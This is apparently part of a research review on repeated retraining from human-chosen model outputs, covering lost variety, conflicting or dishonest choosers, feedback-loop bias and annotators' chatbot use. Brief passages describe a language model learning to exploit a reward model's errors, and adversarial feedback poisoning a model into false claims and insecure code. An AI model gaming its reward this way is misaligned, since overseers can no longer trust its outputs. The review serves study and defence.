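For the first few rounds, keeping all the accumulated choices works almost as well as adding a fixed share. Most of those choices come from early models that had hardly changed, so they also help limit how much retraining changes the model. The difference between the two methods matters for products that retrain hundreds of times, such as those that release a new version every few hours.

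A developer who has kept all the data can restore the safeguard without collecting more by drawing a fixed percentage of each round's training set from the original data. In Ferbach's theorem, the original data can also be outputs saved from the first model, which would keep later models' behaviour close to that of the first.

### Fewer errors and fewer valid answers

Human selection is meant to narrow a model's outputs to some extent. If half of the model's answers are wrong, successful retraining should remove that half. But the same process can also remove correct answers that people like slightly less.

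The speeds are very different. Suppose that half of the answers are wrong, a quarter are correct and in a style choosers like, and a quarter are correct in another style. Choosers prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 90% of the time, and prefer the first style to the second 60% of the time when both answers are correct. Training on the winners of random pairs gives:

| Round | Wrong | Correct, preferred style | Correct, other style |
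|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| 3 | 4% | 56% | 40% |
| 10 | 0% | 86% | 14% |
| 20 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

After three rounds, nearly all the errors are gone and the less popular style is more common than when the loop began. From then on, people have almost no errors left to reject, and each further round mostly removes valid answers. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see it rise and level off but would not see this loss. This is a reason to stop choosing, or at least to stop training on the chosen answers, once the error rate stops falling.

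Mixing in original data limits both kinds of narrowing, toward the preferred style and toward correct answers. If half of each round's data came from the original mix, the preferred style would no longer take over, but 32% of the answers would still be wrong. A better safeguard is to have people check the original answers once and use only the correct ones, with both styles equally represented. This would eliminate the errors, and the preferred style would settle at 55% of the output.

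#### Measuring what remains

Whether a model seems to lose variety can depend on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues tracked the stories that the Think branch of Olmo 3 wrote over the course of its training. A score for variety of words rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A third measure, based on the logical relations between stories, still classed them as distinct.

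Even a reward that treats all correct answers as equal can cause an unwanted loss of variety in a model's answers, although in theory it should preserve every correct answer in its original proportion. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this loss in Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Answers became less varied even on questions the models had not yet solved. By the end, the trained models had solved fewer of the questions than the original models could.

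The likely reason is that a language model doesn't learn each question separately. Once it concentrates on a few answers to the questions it has solved, its answers to the others also become less varied, even though it still needs to try different approaches there. An automatic checker supplied the rewards in that experiment, but the same explanation would apply if people chose the answers.

### How realistic the assumptions are

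Ferbach's theorem for purely chosen data assumes that the new model fits the winners perfectly. In real training, narrowing spreads from one question to another, and sampling error can eliminate some texts even when choosers like them all equally. The theorem's conclusion that tied texts keep their original proportions is therefore too optimistic. Imperfect fitting can also slow the loop if a short round of fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way towards the winners.

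Choosers' tastes may not stay fixed. They might grow tired of what they see most, which would slow the loop, or come to like it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models the second possibility by moving the choosers' taste a little closer to the model's average output after every round. When all the training data are chosen outputs, any text can become the only one the model writes if that text starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the choosers' taste.

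However, the paper's main image experiment is weak evidence about changing tastes. The chooser's taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so over 20 rounds it lost less than a fifth of its original direction. A chooser with a fixed taste for planes would probably have produced much the same result.

Ferbach and colleagues also assume that everyone shares the same reward. Zhao and colleagues showed that random disagreement doesn't change the general result. However, groups with lasting differences in taste can keep several kinds of text in the model's output.

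A more serious problem arises when developers replace people with a reward model and keep updating it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, studied loops in which the language model's outputs become the reward model's next training data. They found that the language model learns to produce poor texts that the reward model overrates, and that feedback on those texts can then reinforce the reward model's mistakes. Ordinary RLHF does not account for how the language model influences the reward model's later training. They added a penalty for this influence, which prevented the problem in tests that included a Llama model with one billion parameters.

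#### Several models training on one another

Companies can also retrain their models on outputs from other companies' models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* cites *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) for the finding that human selection can have the opposite of its intended effect when models retrain on one another's outputs.

A fixed share of original data is harder to guarantee in such a network, because a company may not know which of its training texts came from other models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analysed a network without human selection and found that the amount of synthetic data a model can safely use depends on the other models as well as on its own training. Disturbances can build up as they travel around a circle of models that learn from one another,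 so a mix that is safe for an isolated model may not be safe for a connected one. Exchanging data also makes the models more alike, even if each has its own source of real data.

### Language models with human choosers

Very few experiments have followed a language model through several rounds of human choices while measuring both its errors and its variety. The language experiments in the theoretical papers all replace the chooser:

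| Experiment | Language model | What did the choosing |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* | GPT-2, on news in four subject areas | A simulated taste, based on a program that classifies news by subject |
| Falahati and colleagues | GPT-2 | A rule that prefers texts close to a target length |
| Qiao and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, on news summaries | Word overlap with summaries of technology stories |

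Researchers can use these substitutes to check the mathematics because they know the exact selection rule. The substitutes can't show how strong people's consistent preferences are, or whether those preferences last long enough to dominate the output. Both matter because a 60:40 preference changes the output noticeably in a few rounds, while a 51:49 preference takes about a hundred.

The closest experiment with people is the four-round counter-speech project by Fanton and colleagues. Over time, reviewers discarded fewer drafts and the drafts became less varied, as the theory would predict. This happened even though the original pairs, all from charity workers, still made up 35% of the training data for the fourth-round model.

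But the project didn't also run the loop without selection, so retraining alone could have caused the narrowing. The reviewers also rewrote much of what they accepted, which added new material that Ferbach's theory doesn't cover. Companies such as Meta and Cursor have run far more rounds with real users, but they mostly reported engagement, acceptance and quality. They also changed other parts of their training between versions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of selection.

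The missing comparison would use two copies of one model, both given the same prompts. One copy would train on texts that people chose, and the other on an equal number of texts drawn at random. A third copy could train on people's choices plus a fixed share of original data. Measuring the result would be fairly cheap. In the 60:40 example, one round moves the preferred share by five percentage points, and a sample of 2,500 texts from each copy would typically estimate its share to within about one point. Most of the expense would be paying people to choose again in every round.

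## When choosers disagree, mislead the system or are changed by it

Most of the proofs about repeated selection assume one honest chooser whose tastes never change. In practice, a company and its users may want different things from a model, and some users may choose dishonestly. All of them also keep reading the model's text while their choices train it, so their judgement may shift.

### An owner and a public with different tastes

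*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop with two choosers. The model's owner picks from its outputs and trains the next version on the picks. The public then picks from the new version's outputs, for example by sharing or upvoting them, and those picks join the data the owner chooses from next. Both sides choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Over the rounds, the original data shrink to a negligible share.

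Call a text a favourite if it gets a side's highest possible score. According to the paper, the long-run result depends on how far the two sides' favourites overlap:

- If they have the same favourites, only those survive, and the model narrows fastest.
- If they share some favourites, only the shared ones survive.
- If they share none, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public decides which of them dominate.

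Suppose a model writes short, medium and long news summaries equally often. Each kind has a weight for each side, and a chooser comparing two kinds picks each with probability proportional to its weight for the chooser's side. If each choice is among very many candidates, a side's filter multiplies each kind's share by its weight and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. In the table, both sides filter in every round.

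| Favourites | Owner's weights (short, medium, long) | Public's weights (short, medium, long) | Medium after one round | Medium after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 67% | 97% |
| One shared | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 50% | 80% |
| None shared | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 44% | 65% |

Medium summaries eventually take over in all three cases. When the owner and the public share one favourite, the owner likes short summaries just as much and the public likes long ones just as much, but both kinds disappear because the other side likes them less. Falahati and colleagues call this a "lowest common denominator" effect. When the two sides share no favourite, the public ends up with its second choice.

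The paper also contains an impossibility result. If the two sides' favourites differ, it states, no loop of this kind can do all of the following:

- keep some texts that only the owner favours and some that only the public favours;
- give the same result if the two sides swap tastes;
- give the same result whatever the first model tended to write.

The example with one shared favourite fails only the first of these tests, because nothing that only one side favours survives. It treats the two sides alike and ends with medium summaries from any starting mix.

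#### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

In the table, the owner's and the public's choices both shape the next round. The paper's equations carry forward only the owner's choices, because they assume that the data the owner chooses from always resemble the model's own output. Taken literally, the equations give the public no influence, and short and medium summaries would each end up with half of the output in the last two rows.

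When both sides' choices do count, the owner's advantage depends on the strength of its preferences, not on choosing first. If the public's weight for long summaries in the last row rises from 3 to 5, long summaries reach 63% after three rounds and 90% after ten, although the owner likes them least. The owner keeps control if its preference is stronger than the public's or if it refuses to train on long summaries. Companies can refuse, so the paper's conclusion about their power is plausible, but it depends on a veto that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't include.

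The impossibility result depends on making every text pass both filters. Suppose instead that half of each training set comes from the owner's picks and half from the public's, with both choosing from the same outputs. If the public's weight for long summaries is 5, the model settles at one-third medium and two-thirds long from any starting mix that includes all three kinds. Each side keeps a favourite and neither has a special position, so this loop passes all three tests. It is also closer than the two-filter loop to the mixed group of choosers that Zhao and colleagues studied. A company that wants to preserve variety should therefore pool its choosers' picks rather than require texts that everyone accepts.

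#### The simulations

Falahati and colleagues ran two simulations without human participants. In one, the "texts" were points on a plane, and each side preferred points inside its own circle. When both sides had the same circle, the points had gathered inside it after 100 rounds. When the circles overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap, and when the circles were separate, they gathered in part of the owner's circle.

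In the other experiment, GPT-2 learned to write very short sentences while two rules about word count selected among its outputs. When the rules conflicted, the average length settled at about four words. The public's rule favoured five or six words, but the paper gives the owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. The result supports the claim about the owner's control if the range was three to four, but if it was one to three, the average fell between the two preferred ranges.

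### Choosers who exaggerate

Falahati and colleagues also state that neither side can gain by misreporting its tastes. That follows if the outcome depends only on each side's favourites, but the claim fails if the strength of their preferences also matters, as the summary example shows. If the public's true weight for long summaries is 3, it ends up with medium ones, but if people choose as though the weight were 5, they get the long ones they wanted.

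*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers a group of labelers who each want the trained model to suit their own tastes. It proves that under one existing RLHF method for combining preferences, a single labeler who misreports their preferences can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the benefit to the group.

Preventing this completely can greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that makes honesty the best policy for all k labelers can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth for ten labelers. The proof uses a theorem that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and neither kind of rule serves a varied group well.

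They compromise by estimating each labeler's preferences separately and combining the estimates using the median. Suppose five people's scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last person claims 100 instead of 5, the average jumps from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. Under extra assumptions, the full method leaves labelers little to gain from lying, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. It needs many comparisons from each person, which a company can get more easily from paid annotators than from users who give feedback once a week.

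### Choosing against what users want

A labeler who exaggerates still wants a good model of some kind, but Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider choosers who want the model to get worse, such as people a company might recruit to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They extend the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, in which honest choices drive a model towards the outputs people like best.

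Let φ be the fraction of choices that are dishonest, r the score that honest users give a text, and r̃ the score that dishonest choosers act on. If each choice is among very many candidates, then from one round to the next

change in the average of exp(r) = (1 − φ) × V/A + φ × C/B

Here A and V are the average and variance of exp(r) across the model's outputs, and B is the average of exp(r̃). C is the covariance of exp(r) and exp(r̃), which is positive if dishonest choosers tend to pick what honest users like and negative if they tend to pick what honest users dislike.

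The first term is never negative. If C is positive or zero, the model keeps improving by the honest users' standards, however odd the other choosers' motives are. The loop moves the model away from real preferences only when C is negative and the second term outweighs the first.

Suppose a model writes summaries in the first or third person, and people choose between one of each. Honest choosers prefer the first person 60% of the time, while dishonest choosers, who make up a fraction φ of the total, always pick the third. The first person then wins 0.6 × (1 − φ) of the comparisons, which falls below half once φ exceeds about 17%.

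| Honest users' preference | Dishonest share that reverses the loop |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 44% |

Dishonest choosers can overturn weak preferences most easily, so matters of style are at greater risk than obvious errors, which honest people reject nearly every time. Their influence depends on their share of recorded choices, so a few very active accounts can count for more than many occasional users.

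Wei and Zhang tested the theory with the ten classes of picture that Ferbach and colleagues had used, and with simulated users who ranked planes first among them. When the users chose honestly, planes again became more common. Wei and Zhang then altered a fifth of the preference labels. When they altered labels at random, the model still often favoured planes and cars, although results varied widely between runs. When they chose the alterations to do the most damage, the model ended up producing mostly the three classes that users liked least.

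One round of honest choosing gave an average of 6.4, on a scale where an even mix of classes scores 5.5. The various targeted alterations cancelled nearly all of that gain, holding the average between 5.5 and 5.6.

These experiments assume an adversary that can learn what a rival's users like because its own users have the same tastes. They also involve only pictures. For text, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a single user who can only send prompts and give feedback could cause a language model to make false factual claims and write insecure code. It argues that companies should stop treating unfiltered user feedback as low-risk.

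#### Why original data are only a partial defence

Original data pull a model back towards its starting mix, whichever way the choices push it. Suppose a third of the choices in the summary example are dishonest, so the first person wins only 40% of the time. The table gives its long-run share when the model chooses between random pairs in every round.

| Original data in each round | All choices honest | One-third dishonest |
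|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 10% | 79% | 21% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

When half the training data is original, the model never moves far in the wrong direction, but it also gains little from honest choices. The original data contains no information about which way users wanted the model to move. Wei and Zhang found the same in their image experiment, where adding real pictures kept the classes closer to their original proportions but did not turn the model back towards what users preferred.

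Another defence is to discard choices that look unusual. Wei and Zhang warn that this can exclude the honest choices of real minorities, while a careful adversary can stay close enough to the norm to avoid detection. Companies can instead check each account's choices against those of trusted people on a small set of examples. This is safest for questions with a right answer, since disagreement about style isn't evidence of bad faith.

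### People who learn a model's bias

Honest choosers can also change over time. The theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* assumes that people's tastes move towards what a model shows them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people's judgements actually shift in this way, using experiments with 1,401 participants.

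In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network. They answered first, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's became steadily more biased. They said "more sad" 50% of the time before the interaction began and 61% in the last of six blocks. They couldn't have copied those answers, because the network had not yet responded to that set of faces.

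In a comparison group, people saw answers from other people instead, and their own answers barely changed. Two more groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing:

- People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55% in the last block.
- People who saw human answers but believed they came from AI also reached 55%.

Both the network's consistency and the "AI" label therefore added to its influence.

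#### Why the network exaggerated the lean

The network picked up more bias than its training data contained because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a bias of 3 percentage points towards "more sad", it showed the same bias. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it answered "more sad" for every set. The random answers gave it nothing else to learn, so its best guess was always the slightly more common answer. A language model that samples its replies in proportion to their probability wouldn't do this automatically, but strong optimisation against a reward model can exaggerate a small bias in a similar way.

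#### Accurate models and real products

Learning from a model can improve people's judgement as well as bias it. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points after 30 trials, and by about 5 points in a follow-up with five blocks of trials. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had equally large effects. People may therefore be unable to report how much a biased model has changed their judgement.

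Glickman and Sharot also tried images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38% after they had seen some of these pictures. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

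The sessions were short, and nobody tested whether the effects lasted. The main task had a correct answer, unlike most choices between two pieces of writing. The researchers didn't train a second network on the influenced people's answers, so the experiment covers only one pass from people to a machine and back.

Even so, a developer could miss much of the network's error by comparing it only with people who already use it. The network answered "more sad" 12 percentage points more often than people who had never used it, but only 4 points more often than people in their last block of using it. The gap was smaller because the users' answers had moved towards the network's, which had not changed.

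### When people's beliefs come back to them as evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what could happen if such influence ran in both directions for a long time. In the model, many people estimate the same unknown number. Each makes noisy measurements and also consults an AI system that has learned from everyone's current estimates. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimates.

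Whether the group finds the truth depends on one product:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Trust here is the weight that one party gives to another's stated belief, where 1 means as much weight as its own. The product is the weight a piece of evidence has when it returns to the users after passing through the AI. If the product is 0.9, the evidence counts for less after each round trip, so its total influence is limited. At 1.1, its weight grows each time, and errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything people observe later. Qiu and colleagues prove that above 1 the group almost never settles on the true value, and in their numerical runs it became confident of a false one.

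With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to pass the threshold. A popular chatbot may still be below it, because people and systems give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns from sources other than its users, such as running code.

#### Evidence from simulations and chat records

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with a language model instead of equations. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and summarised them for the group. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about human groups, because one model played every part and the instructions specified how far each simulated person should trust the authority.

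They also examined about 838,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public record of how 167,000 people used ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The results were mixed:

- Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo.
- On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model.
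- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after switches, but only two were statistically significant.

A sudden change when a new version replaces an old one is harder to explain by slow social trends. But a new version can change what people use a chatbot for, even if it doesn't change what they think. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies are best placed to find out, because they can randomly assign different versions to different users.

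### Annotators who use chatbots for their work

Someone paid to choose outputs can pass on a model's habits without adopting them, by having a chatbot do the work. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and the summaries that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

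Soon afterwards, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at about a third on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In a second study there, asking workers not to use language models and showing them the abstract as an image reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%. The summaries suspected of being model-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they resembled one another much more. A project that checked only the quality of each summary would have had no reason to reject them.

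Habits and tools have changed since then. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys about drones and privacy with 250 people in mid-2025. They flagged people for suspected AI use if they copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted in an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked a separate Prolific group not to use AI, they flagged no one.

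The flagged answers to a question about data handling were longer and more alike in meaning. They covered more themes, but only 11% asked for data to be deleted, compared with 30% of the other answers. Flagged participants also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the other participants. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether a chatbot answered those questions or people clicked carelessly. They had no proof of who used AI, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the gap between platforms may reflect organised groups.

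None of these three studies measured choices between candidates. Choosing the better of two short texts takes so little effort that a chatbot would hardly help, but people might ask one to compare two long reports for them.

When a chatbot's choice disagrees with people's preferences, it affects the training loop in the same way as a dishonest choice. Suppose people prefer one style 60% of the time and the chatbot always prefers the other. If chatbots made 8% of the choices, the style people prefer would be chosen 55% of the time. If they made 84%, it would be chosen only 10% of the time, and the loop would train the model towards the style people like less.

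### Detecting a change in the choosers

A selection loop relies on people noticing the model's mistakes. If they have picked up its habits, or have asked a similar model for the answer, their approval partly reflects the model's own tendencies. They then reject fewer candidates, as they would if the model had improved, so the usual warning signs disappear.

The most direct test is to keep some choosers away from the model's outputs, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their unaided group. Every few rounds, a developer could give a fixed set of old comparisons to regular choosers and to newcomers. If only the regulars' answers change, exposure to the model is the likely cause. If regulars prefer a certain style 65% of the time and newcomers 60%, about 1,500 independent judgements from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

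If both groups change, the cause is harder to identify. Public taste may have changed on its own, or the newcomers may have been influenced by chatbots elsewhere. Xu and Malkin cite a finding by Yakura and colleagues that people now more often use words typical of language models, such as "delve". Judgements collected before a model's release can't have been influenced by it, so they are worth keeping, although they become outdated as subjects and standards change.

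A second AI model is a poor substitute for an independent group of people. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, labels from GPT-4 and Llama scored 0.62 against each other, but each set scored below 0.5 against the unaided human labels.

To detect chatbot use among annotators, Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text, and asking open questions that people and chatbots tend to answer differently. When they asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153. Blocking copy and paste was less useful. Among Mechanical Turk participants who couldn't copy and paste, at least 27% still appeared to use AI, and 29% gave useless or off-topic answers. Blocking also removed the researchers' best evidence of which answers came from a chatbot.
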